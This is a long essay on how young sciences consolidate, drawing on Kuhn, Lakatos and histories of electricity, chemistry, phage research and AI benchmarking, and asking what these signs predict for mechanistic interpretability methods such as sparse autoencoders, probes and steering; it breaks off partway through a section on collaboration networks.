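# Signs that a young science is consolidating, and what they predict for mechanistic interpretability

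## What does it mean for a young science to consolidate?

A scientific field consolidates as its researchers come to share problems, methods, standards of proof and basic results. A physicist who starts on a new problem today can take Newton's laws of motion and much else for granted. People who studied light in the early seventeenth century had almost no shared assumptions to start from, because they disagreed about what light was and which observations a theory of light had to explain. Historians and philosophers have tried to describe how fields move from this kind of disagreement to agreement on the basics.

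Their descriptions bear on mechanistic interpretability, a young field whose researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many of these researchers hope their work will help people check whether advanced AI systems are safe. People need some idea of what consolidation looks like, and how strong it is as evidence, before they can say whether interpretability is becoming a mature science.

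### Kuhn's stages

The best-known account is Thomas Kuhn's, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn starts with the period before a field reaches any agreement. In the first half of the eighteenth century, people who studied electricity fell into several groups. One group took attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each could explain its favourite effects and struggled with the rest. These were rival schools, meaning groups in one field that disagree about its basic objects, methods or aims. Kuhn insists that their members were scientists, who did experiments and mostly read each other's work. But without a common base, writers in such a field tend to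 start again from the foundations, and they spend as much of their books arguing with other schools as studying nature.

Fact-gathering at this stage is haphazard because, without a shared theory, all facts look about equally relevant. The natural histories compiled by Francis Bacon and his followers listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which wasn't useful for a long time. They also left out details that later proved important. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

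Then someone produces a striking result. Several believers in the electrical fluid tried to bottle it, and their attempts led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that can give its handler a severe shock. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar, and his success was the best argument for his theory of electricity. Kuhn argued that such an achievement can found a research tradition if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. It need not explain everything; Franklin's theory never fully accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

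Kuhn uses "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and standards within which a mature science works. Once most researchers in a field have accepted a paradigm, they do what he calls normal science, which is routine puzzle-solving within it. They stop arguing about fundamentals. They build special equipment, measure a few chosen things far more precisely than anyone had before, and report the results in short articles for colleagues instead of books for the educated public. When a researcher can't solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the researcher, not the paradigm. A field that doesn't yet have a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic.

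Normal science also turns up anomalies, results that the accepted framework rules out or cannot explain. Most do little to weaken the framework. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the theory was wrong. Kuhn doubts that any general rule identifies which anomalies will become serious. Some do because they call a fundamental principle into question, others because they block a practical application, as errors in astronomy did for the design of calendars, or because they last too long.

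If a serious anomaly persists, the field may enter a crisis. Researchers patch the paradigm in different ways until they no longer agree on what it is. Sometimes ordinary methods solve the problem after all, and sometimes the field puts it aside for a later generation. In the remaining cases, a new framework appears and, after a struggle, replaces the old one. Kuhn holds that scientists give up a paradigm only by adopting another.

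### Two senses of "paradigm"

Readers of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean too many things, and one sympathetic critic counted at least twenty-two uses. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn distinguished two senses. The first is the whole framework that a scientific community shares, including formal laws, favoured models, values such as accuracy and consistency, and worked problems. He renamed this the disciplinary matrix. The second sense covers only the worked problems, which newcomers learn from and later work copies. He called these exemplars.

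He thought this second sense was the deeper one. Physics students often understand a chapter perfectly but cannot do the exercises at the end. They know that force equals mass times acceleration, but they have not yet learned to see a falling stone, a pendulum and a pair of linked springs as cases of it. Researchers learn in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as something like a pendulum with all its weight at a point. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a real pendulum, which has its weight spread out, as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water flowing from a hole in a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. One law of nature covers all three problems, but knowing its wording would have been nearly useless to anyone who had not worked through such cases.

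The book had tied a field's maturity to its first paradigm. In the postscript, Kuhn also revised this view, holding that even the early schools have paradigms and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. A mature field's paradigm identifies puzzles that clever people can solve and supplies clues to the solutions. So asking whether a field has a paradigm is less informative than it sounds.

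### Lakatos's test

Kuhn describes how a community behaves, but a community might behave the same way around a bad theory. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 radio talk, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test of the theories themselves. He judged research programmes, each a series of theories with a common "hard core" that supporters refuse to give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He argued that every programme always has unsolved anomalies, so failures alone cannot separate good programmes from bad, but predictions of new facts can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme progresses if each new version predicts something that neither its rivals nor common knowledge would lead one to expect, and if some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict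 that a comet would return, and it did, after both men were dead. A programme degenerates if its supporters only patch old failures, or if its new predictions keep turning out false. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose adherents explained only after the event why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward Russia. A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos asked critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades before they start to progress. Historians can reasonably follow that advice, but it is hard to follow for anyone who has to decide soon whether to rely on a young field.

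### Four signs, and why they come apart

Kuhn's account suggests four signs of consolidation. Newcomers learn the field from shared exemplars, researchers have standard tests whose results both sides of a dispute accept, they recognise roughly the same anomalies, and the number of rival schools falls. A specialist journal, a society and a place in the university curriculum are less reliable signs. Kuhn observed that these used to accompany a field's first paradigm but later acquired a prestige of their own, which gives a field reason to seek them before it has a paradigm.

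The four signs need not appear together. Rival schools can survive among researchers who share exemplars and tests. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists based their research on the same working rules of combining weights while they disputed, sometimes vehemently, whether atoms existed.

A standard test can also hide an anomaly. In the 1770s chemists measured the "goodness" of air by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas that remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and they expected from experience that any other gas would leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume. Joseph Priestley had thought the gas was nitrous oxide a year earlier, but in 1775 both he and Antoine Lavoisier identified it as a form of common air because of this result. Only much later, and partly by accident, did Priestley try other proportions. With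 four times as much nitric oxide, almost no gas remained. The standard recipe depended on the assumption that no gas behaves as oxygen does, so chemists who used only that recipe could not discover that the assumption was false.

Agreement about anomalies is ambiguous for another reason. It may mean that a field's expectations are precise enough to be proved wrong, which is healthy, or that its framework is failing. Kuhn saw no clear line between an ordinary puzzle and the counterexample that starts a crisis. The number of rival schools can fall because evidence persuades people, but also because the winners stop reading the losers' work or because someone with power intervenes, as the Soviet Communist Party did when it persecuted Mendelian geneticists.

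### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. In a typical design, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights and adds up the results. Its output, called its activation, is this sum if positive and zero otherwise. A layer of 512 neurons turns any input into a list of 512 activations, which we can picture as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. Developers design the training process that sets the weights automatically, but in almost all cases they do not know how the finished network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find out by reverse engineering, which means splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. This method depends heavily on choosing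 the right parts.

The obvious choice is the neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. A curve at that angle is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. A feature may have its own neuron, but it can also correspond to a direction in the space of activations, that is, a fixed mixture of several neurons. The classic example comes from networks that represent words as arrows. Subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

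Features connect to each other through weights, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Claims about circuits can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For the curve detectors, researchers also set all the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and got units that behaved much like the trained ones.

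Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two such neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible connections. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having the features share neurons. Olah and colleagues saw something like this one layer after the clean car detector, where the network had spread its "car" feature over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs.

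Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network could store all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

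The trick works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose each arrow has length one, and a feature's reading is how far the stored arrow extends in that feature's direction. When one feature is on, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the two far corners have readings of −0.81. The network can recover the right answer by cutting off the negative and small positive values. When two features that are not neighbours are on, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the corner between them, which is off, has a reading of 0.62, so cutting off small values no longer gives the right answer.

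If superposition is real, researchers need a way to undo it. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation arrow x, it computes

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the whole SAE to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

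‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which grows when the sum fails to match the original arrow. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f's to zero. The researcher chooses the dictionary size and λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs on eight billion sets of activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and closely studied a dictionary with 4,096. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable, but they found no single satisfactory metric for success.

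An SAE produces features that the researcher must then interpret, whereas a probe tests for a concept the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French. The researcher collects activations for many labelled sentences and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the concept. The network may still not use that information, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

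Steering is a more direct test of causes. While the network runs, the researcher adds a direction to its activations, or removes one, to change its behaviour. The activations x become x + αd, where α sets the strength. If adding the "French" direction makes a model answer English questions in French, that direction affects what the model does. Bricken and colleagues thought a good set of features should, among other things, let researchers make predictable changes of this kind.

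### From vision models to language models

The order in which these ideas appeared is part of the evidence about consolidation. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and dealt largely with image classifiers. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the hidden layers of an image classifier respond to. Many people in machine learning doubted that networks had any intelligible structure inside, so documenting some counted as a contribution. Researchers reported polysemantic neurons in 2016, and from 2018 Chris Olah stressed how much trouble they would cause. *Zoom In* followed in March 2020, claiming that features are the basic units of networks and that circuits connect them.

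The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and focused mostly on language models. Several groups proposed SAEs or closely related methods between late 2022 and October 2023. Over the next two years, researchers applied the method to much larger models and began to trace circuits among the features they found. By mid-2025, Sharkey thought the second wave had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense and proposed parameter decomposition as a possible way out. This method splits a network's weights instead of its activations.

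### Mature, true and useful

Even if interpretability is consolidating, we would need separate evidence that it explains networks correctly, and further evidence that it will help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

Maturity depends on what researchers share, so a mature science can still be wrong. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy shared a great deal, and Kuhn counts their work as a research tradition with a paradigm, but they were wrong that the planets circle the earth. Lakatos makes the general point that commitment to a belief, however strong, does not turn it into knowledge.

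Whether an explanation is true depends on the network it describes, and interpretability can pose that question unusually precisely. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. The two can differ even in very simple cases. Researchers took apart a small network that does clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The explanation that it adds and carries as people do would predict every correct answer but get the steps wrong.

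Usefulness for alignment is different again, because it depends on what people can do with a result. A probe that reliably warns of dangerous behaviour would be useful even if nobody could explain why it worked. A true account of a toy network may help no one. Usefulness also depends on timing, since an explanation that researchers complete after a system has done harm comes too late to prevent that harm, even if the explanation is true and the field is mature.

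## How did other sciences consolidate?

The four signs of consolidation can appear in different orders. Awkward experimental results came first in eighteenth-century electricity, Kuhn's main case, and in nineteenth-century chemistry. In the study of bacterial viruses in the 1940s and in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, an organiser set up a common standard before researchers agreed on much else.

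### Electricity and the Leyden jar

The Leyden jar was a bottle of water with a wire through its cork. To charge it, someone held the jar in one hand and brought the wire to a spinning glass globe that another person rubbed. Touching the wire with the other hand then gave a far worse shock than the globe itself did. Ewald von Kleist, a churchman in Pomerania, discovered this effect in October 1745, and people in Pieter van Musschenbroek's laboratory in Leiden found it independently soon afterwards.

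Electricians already had a rule that an object being charged should rest on an insulator, such as glass or wax, so that the electricity could not escape into the ground. The Leyden jar was an exception to this rule, because it took a strong charge only when something, such as a person's body, connected its outside to the ground.

Benjamin Franklin, a printer in Philadelphia, had most of the ideas he needed before he explained the jar. In *Experiments with Electricity*, a letter dated 11 July 1747, he described two people, A and B, standing on wax. A rubs a glass tube and B draws a spark from it. Someone standing on the floor can then get a spark from either of them, but A and B get a stronger one from each other, and afterwards neither has any charge. Franklin concluded that rubbing doesn't create electricity. He thought that all bodies normally hold a share of a single electrical fluid,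 and that A had lost to the tube what B had gained from it. He called B positive and A negative.

Later that month Franklin applied the same bookkeeping to the jar. Suppose the inside and the outside each start with 20 units of fluid, and each stroke of the tube adds one unit to the inside. No fluid can pass through the glass, but the surplus inside drives one unit off the outer surface and away through the hand, which is necessary because the fluid needs a way out. After one stroke there are 21 units inside and 19 outside. After twenty there are 40 inside and none outside, so charging stops. The total is 40 units throughout, so a charged jar contains as much electricity as an uncharged one.

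This account suggested further experiments. In a letter of 29 April 1749, Franklin reported that the shock was the same if he held the jar by the wire and touched the outside. To find where the charge was, he poured the water from a charged jar into a second bottle, which gave no shock. When he refilled the first jar from a teapot, it still gave a shock, so the charge had stayed with the glass. A flat pane between two sheets of lead worked just as well as a bottle. These experiments were an exemplar that anyone with some glass and metal could repeat and extend.

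Historians have since corrected parts of Kuhn's story. Kuhn presents the Leyden jar as the result of attempts to bottle an electrical fluid. John Heilbron's *Electricity in the 17th and 18th Centuries* (1979) gives a larger part to accident. Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who visited Musschenbroek's laboratory, tried to electrify water on his own and held the bottle because he didn't know he was supposed to insulate it. The field was also less divided than Kuhn suggests. By the late 1740s many electricians in continental Europe accepted the theory of Jean-Antoine Nollet, a French lecturer who explained attraction and repulsion by streams of fluid flowing into and out of charged bodies. Franklin therefore spent years displacing a leading theory. Nollet published a book of letters against him in 1753 and kept followers in France long afterward.

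Franklin's success did not end the argument about what electricity is. He had never fully explained why negatively charged bodies repel each other. In 1759 Franz Aepinus explained it by supposing that particles of ordinary matter repel each other, which many readers found hard to believe. In the same year Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids instead of Franklin's one. No experiment of the time could decide between one fluid and two, but electricians could work without an answer. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who in 1785 measured how electrical force weakens with distance, preferred the two-fluid theory.

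Practical use came quickly. In the 1749 letter Franklin was a little chagrined to have found nothing useful to mankind. But he had already reported, in July 1747, that pointed pieces of metal draw off charge at a distance, and in 1750 he proposed pointed rods to protect buildings from lightning. The Royal Society heard an account of his book on 9 May 1751. A year later French experimenters following his proposal drew sparks from a storm cloud, and by the end of 1752 there were lightning rods in Philadelphia. Rods protect buildings by carrying the stroke safely to the ground. Franklin had seen this possibility, but he also hoped that the points would quietly drain a cloud of its electricity, which they don't do to any useful extent. The invention depended on the discovery that lightning is electrical, but not on a correct theory of electricity.

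### Chemistry and the Karlsruhe Congress

By the 1850s chemists could measure accurately how much of each element a compound contained, but they could not agree on how many atoms of each it had. Water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its smallest particle has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom and the formula is HO. If the particle has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much and the formula is H₂O. Chemists could not tell which formula was right by weighing alone, and the choice affected the formula of every other compound that contains oxygen. They also disagreed about whether a carbon atom weighed 6 or 12 times as much as a hydrogen atom. August Kekulé's textbook of 1861 listed nineteen formulas for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar.

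According to the Science History Institute's *Setting the Table*, the trouble this caused students led Kekulé, Adolphe Wurtz and Carl Weltzien to call a congress. Forty-five chemists signed the invitation, which listed the points in dispute, including the meanings of "atom" and "molecule". About 140 attended the meeting in Karlsruhe from 3 to 5 September 1860. Wurtz's minutes, *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe*, were first published in 1929.

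Stanislao Cannizzaro, a professor in Genoa, had the best answer, which he had set out in 1858 in a pamphlet that most of its recipients ignored. His answer relied on Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. If Avogadro was right, each molecule of oxygen supplies two molecules of steam, so it must split in half. A molecule of oxygen therefore contains at least two atoms, and chemists who treated the atom and the molecule of an element as the same thing were bound to get confused.

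The hypothesis also gives a way to weigh atoms. A gas's density relative to hydrogen gives the relative weight of its molecules, and chemical analysis gives each element's share of that weight. If the hydrogen molecule, which has two atoms, is assigned a weight of 2, a methane molecule weighs 16. Methane is 75% carbon, so its molecule contains 12 units of carbon by weight. Carbon monoxide weighs 28 and is 43% carbon, and carbon dioxide weighs 44 and is 27% carbon, so each also contains 12. Ethylene weighs 28 and is 86% carbon, so it contains 24. Cannizzaro took the smallest amount of an element found in any molecule as the weight of one atom, so carbon weighs 12 and ethylene has two carbon atoms.

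The French chemist Charles Gerhardt had used equal gas volumes to reform the formulas of organic chemistry, but he refused to treat Avogadro's hypothesis as a truth about molecules, partly because some vapours did not fit it. Sal ammoniac vapour, for example, has about half the expected density. Cannizzaro told the congress that heat splits each molecule of sal ammoniac into one of ammonia and one of hydrogen chloride, so the same weight takes up twice the space. This explanation was convenient, but it could be tested. In 1862 Leopold von Pebal, who had attended the congress, let the vapour diffuse and partly separated the two gases, because the lighter ammonia spreads faster.

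Cannizzaro also checked his weights without using gases. For most solid elements, the atomic weight multiplied by the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree comes to roughly 6 calories. Gerhardt's weight for mercury, 100, gives about 3.3, while Cannizzaro's 200 gives about 6.7. Cannizzaro admitted that carbon did not fit this rule, and suggested that some other cause was hiding the pattern. Gerhardt's weights for metals also conflicted with evidence from crystal shapes, which mineral chemists took seriously and organic chemists ignored. Cannizzaro complained that this had produced "two different chemistries", in which one substance could have two formulas.

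The congress did not adopt his system. Several speakers objected to settling questions of principle by vote, and the congress expressed only the wish that chemists put a bar through symbols for doubled atomic weights. Wurtz also records that Adolph Strecker would use the new weights in his papers but thought it too early to put them in elementary textbooks. The pamphlet had more influence than the vote. Chemists received copies on the last day, according to Leach's *Periodic Table* database. Lothar Meyer, who was there, read it afterwards and recalled that the scales fell from his eyes. He based a textbook on the new weights in 1864.

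Another participant, Dmitri Mendeleev, published his periodic table in 1869, with the elements in order of atomic weight. This order depended on the right weights. With the older weights of 6 for carbon and 8 for oxygen, carbon comes before lithium (7) and oxygen before nitrogen (14). With the new weights, the sequence runs lithium, beryllium, boron, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, and then sodium, the next element then known, which behaves like lithium. Mendeleev left gaps for missing elements and predicted their properties. Chemists found three of these elements, gallium, scandium and germanium, between 1875 and 1886. Lakatos asked for predictions of this kind, and they are better evidence for the system than any agreement reached in Karlsruhe.

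Chemists recognised anomalies before they agreed on the framework. Agreeing on atomic weights settled the formulas but left open whether atoms were real or only a convenient device for calculation. That dispute continued until Jean Perrin's experiments on tiny suspended particles around 1908.

Industry was using chemistry before any of this. Jean-Baptiste Dumas reminded the congress that twenty years earlier manufacturers had relied on Jöns Jacob Berzelius's older table of atomic weights. William Perkin had discovered the first successful synthetic dye in 1856. The new formulas soon helped industry too. In 1868 Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann worked out that alizarin, the red dye in madder root, derives from a hydrocarbon in coal tar. They made the dye in the laboratory, and it soon became a commercial product.

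### The phage group

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. One particle enters a cell, and half an hour later the cell bursts and releases about 200 more. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had moved to the United States, thought studying phages might be the simplest way to study heredity. From 1940 he taught physics at Vanderbilt University. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology.

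By 1943 Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria had solved a problem in a way that others could copy. They asked whether bacteria become resistant to a phage because contact with it changes them, or because a few have already mutated by chance. They grew many small cultures separately, spread each on a dish covered with phage, and counted the survivors. If contact caused resistance, the cultures would have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance close to the mean. If the mutations happened before contact, a culture in which one occurred early would have many resistant descendants. In one set of 20 cultures, eleven had no survivors and one had 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance nearly 700, so the mutations must have come before contact.

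Few people could build on such work because most laboratories used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so no one could compare the results. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. They called this the phage treaty. It was not based on a theory of the gene. It was closer to a standard test than to any of the other signs, because once two laboratories used the same viruses, different results meant a real disagreement.

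Training came next, when Delbrück started a summer course in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. The course ran for 26 successive years, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test that included multiplying and dividing large numbers. More than 400 people took the course, including the physicist Leo Szilard in 1947. Of about 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised researchers on phages or bacterial genetics. The first phage meeting, in 1947, had eight participants, and later meetings drew hundreds.

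The sociologist Nicholas Mullins built a general model from this case in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). As Harvey explains in *Social Research Glossary* (2012), it has four stages:

1. A few scientists come to see a problem in a similar way. They may not know each other.
2. Pairs and trios begin to correspond, collaborate and recruit. Without some research success at this point, the group goes no further.
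3. A cluster forms at one or a few institutions, usually with at least three established researchers and their students. It has a name and its own culture.
4. The students get jobs elsewhere, and the field becomes a specialty with regular training and posts. It also becomes more impersonal.

Mullins thought that most groups never affect their science, and that to succeed a group needs a research programme, a leader who can organise people, a place to train students, and money. Harvey objects that Mullins gave only a few unsystematic examples to show that the model is general, and that anomalies and crises play no part in the model. The second objection limits what we can infer from the stages, because a group could go through all four with good organisation and generous funding, whatever the quality of its ideas.

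One of the phage group's results came in 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the protein of phage T2 with radioactive sulphur and its DNA with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages attach to bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever stayed outside. Most of the labelled protein came off, while most of the labelled DNA had entered the bacteria. Oswald Avery's group had reported in 1944 that DNA could transfer inherited traits between bacteria, but many biologists remained doubtful until Hershey and Chase's experiment. *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1* (Asija and Teschke, 2018) lists other discoveries made with phages, including messenger RNA, which carries instructions from DNA to the parts of the cell that make protein.

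The treaty had a drawback, as the nitric oxide test did for eighteenth-century chemists. All seven phages normally kill the cells they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium and its descendants for many generations. Delbrück had not seen this in his own phages and doubted that it happened. André Lwoff, working in Paris with a different bacterium, demonstrated it in 1950.

Practical benefits took decades. In 1968 a group of British experts compared the state of biology to that of physics in the first 25 years of the century (quoted in Olby, *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, 1990), but there was still little to sell. By then, phage researchers had noticed that some bacteria cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and in the early 1970s biologists began using the enzymes responsible to splice genes. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria,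 38 years after the treaty. Doctors had treated infections with phages since about 1920, but without using the phage group's discoveries.

### Artificial intelligence and its benchmarks

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces AI's rival schools to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got going. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human problem-solving. John McCarthy wanted machines that reason by formal logic. Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence would emerge from many limited modules working together, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. They disagreed about what intelligence is and about whether a good theory of it should resemble the brain, resemble thought or be mathematically rigorous. McCarthy later regretted that the groups had become "separate empires".

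Computers were too weak to settle the matter, so researchers demonstrated their methods on toy problems such as stacking virtual blocks. Funders did not press them. ARPA, the US defence research agency later renamed DARPA, funded people rather than projects, and gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963. A DARPA-commissioned history describes programme managers judging projects partly by how nervous the speaker looked. Funding dried up in the 1980s, when expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, failed to meet commercial expectations.

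In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in which researchers' programs would transcribe recordings they had not processed before. The score would be the share of words transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, but everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A system from Carnegie Mellon University used rules about language, while one from the company BBN used a statistical model that learned probabilities from recorded speech. To general surprise, the statistical model won narrowly. It won easily the next year, when five more teams joined.

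Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Two contests overcame that dismissal after years of argument had failed to, even though everyone involved knew that the score was crude, since it counted a wrong "the" as heavily as a wrong name. The method spread to other parts of AI and became known as benchmarking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the usual components of a benchmark: a task, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public ranking.

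The idea of shared tests predates DARPA's use of it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a dataset of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, which W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs offered in 1963 to mail to anyone who asked. It was useful at once, because it showed that a method that had recognised 78.4% of characters in its inventors' own test recognised only 19.6% of Highleyman's. Yet AI as a whole did not organise around shared tests for another quarter of a century. The most likely reason DARPA succeeded where Highleyman had not is that it had money to give out when researchers had few other sources of funding.

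A score lets people compare methods without agreeing on a theory, and for 25 years many kinds of method coexisted. Decision trees were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models in the 2000s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photograph-classification contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it was much larger and its makers had trained it on graphics chips. Many researchers had looked down on neural networks until then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that only striking results on a benchmark everyone understood changed their minds.

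Koch and Peterson argue that the field then narrowed into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people and searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The other approaches "faded away" as a share of the rapidly growing field, but the number of papers about them stayed roughly level, so they did not necessarily lose researchers.

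Koch and Peterson put part of the blame on benchmarks. If researchers need a record score to publish in a good venue, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current record-holder. This is plausible, but benchmarks alone don't narrow the range of methods, because in Koch and Peterson's own history a variety of methods survived the first 25 years of benchmarks. By 2013, though, neural networks could exploit graphics chips and huge datasets far better than their rivals could, and technology companies had the money to supply both. Journals had also once encouraged other measures of success, such as graphs of how much a program learned from a given number of examples, but these became rarer as tables of scores became the norm.

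Researchers could use the scores to tell which methods worked best on a given task, but not what intelligence is or why the winning networks work. In a 2017 speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, was furious. He did not claim that the theory existed, but argued that it would be foolish to give up methods that work because nobody can yet explain them. Mechanistic interpretability developed without such a theory. Koch and Peterson call large networks "completely opaque to mechanical interpretation", which is too strong because researchers had already found circuits in image classifiers.

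As in chemistry, the first practical uses came before consolidation. By the early 1980s expert systems were reading laboratory measurements and sorting bank loans. Systems from the benchmarking era came into use within a decade of the first contest, and by 1996 American banks were using neural networks to read cheques.

### The four histories compared

The signs of maturity would not have predicted when a science first had a practical use. Chemists and AI researchers had useful products while they were still arguing about fundamentals. Researchers in electricity waited about five years for a practical use after Franklin explained the Leyden jar, and molecular biologists waited decades. The timing depended heavily on whether an application needed a deep explanation or only a reliable effect.

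People can create some of the signs on purpose. Delbrück and DARPA each established a common standard within a few years, but nobody could have planned the discovery of the Leyden jar. Interpretability researchers could also set a common standard, though one chosen early may hide whatever it leaves out, as Delbrück's seven phages did. Because all four fields succeeded, we cannot use them to estimate how often a field with the same signs turns out to be wrong.

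| Field | First sign | What agreement settled | What stayed open | First practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Anomaly: the Leyden jar, 1745–46 | How a jar stores charge | One fluid or two | Lightning rod, 1752 |
| Chemistry | Anomalies: odd vapour densities, by the 1850s | Atomic weights and formulas | Whether atoms are real | Before 1860; synthetic alizarin soon after 1868 |
| Phage research | Standard materials, 1944 | Comparable results; DNA as the genetic material | Dormant viruses, until 1950 | Engineered insulin, 1982 |
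| Artificial intelligence | Standard test, 1987 | Which methods score best | What intelligence is; why networks work | Expert systems, by the early 1980s; cheque reading, by 1996 |

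## Do these signs tell a sound science from an unsound one?

A sign of consolidation is good evidence that a field is sound only if unsound fields usually lack it, and we cannot learn whether they do from four successful fields. Researchers have tried to measure consolidation directly using large databases of papers, and their data include a few fields that failed.

### Collaboration networks

In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) built a network of authors for each of nine fields, linking any two who had written a paper together. A new field starts as many small, separate groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser reasoned that these groups can collaborate widely only once they share questions, concepts and methods, so the network should become better connected as the field consolidates.

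They found that the number of links follows a simple rule:

E = E_i N^α

Here N is the number of authors so far and E is the total number of links between them. The constants E_i and α differ from field to field. If α is 1, doubling the authors doubles the links, so the average author has no more co-authors than before. If α is above 1, the network grows denser. Each link joins two people, so the average author has this many links:

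2E/N = 2E_i N^(α−1)

Once this average passes a threshold, the separate groups join into one connected cluster that grows to include most authors in the field.

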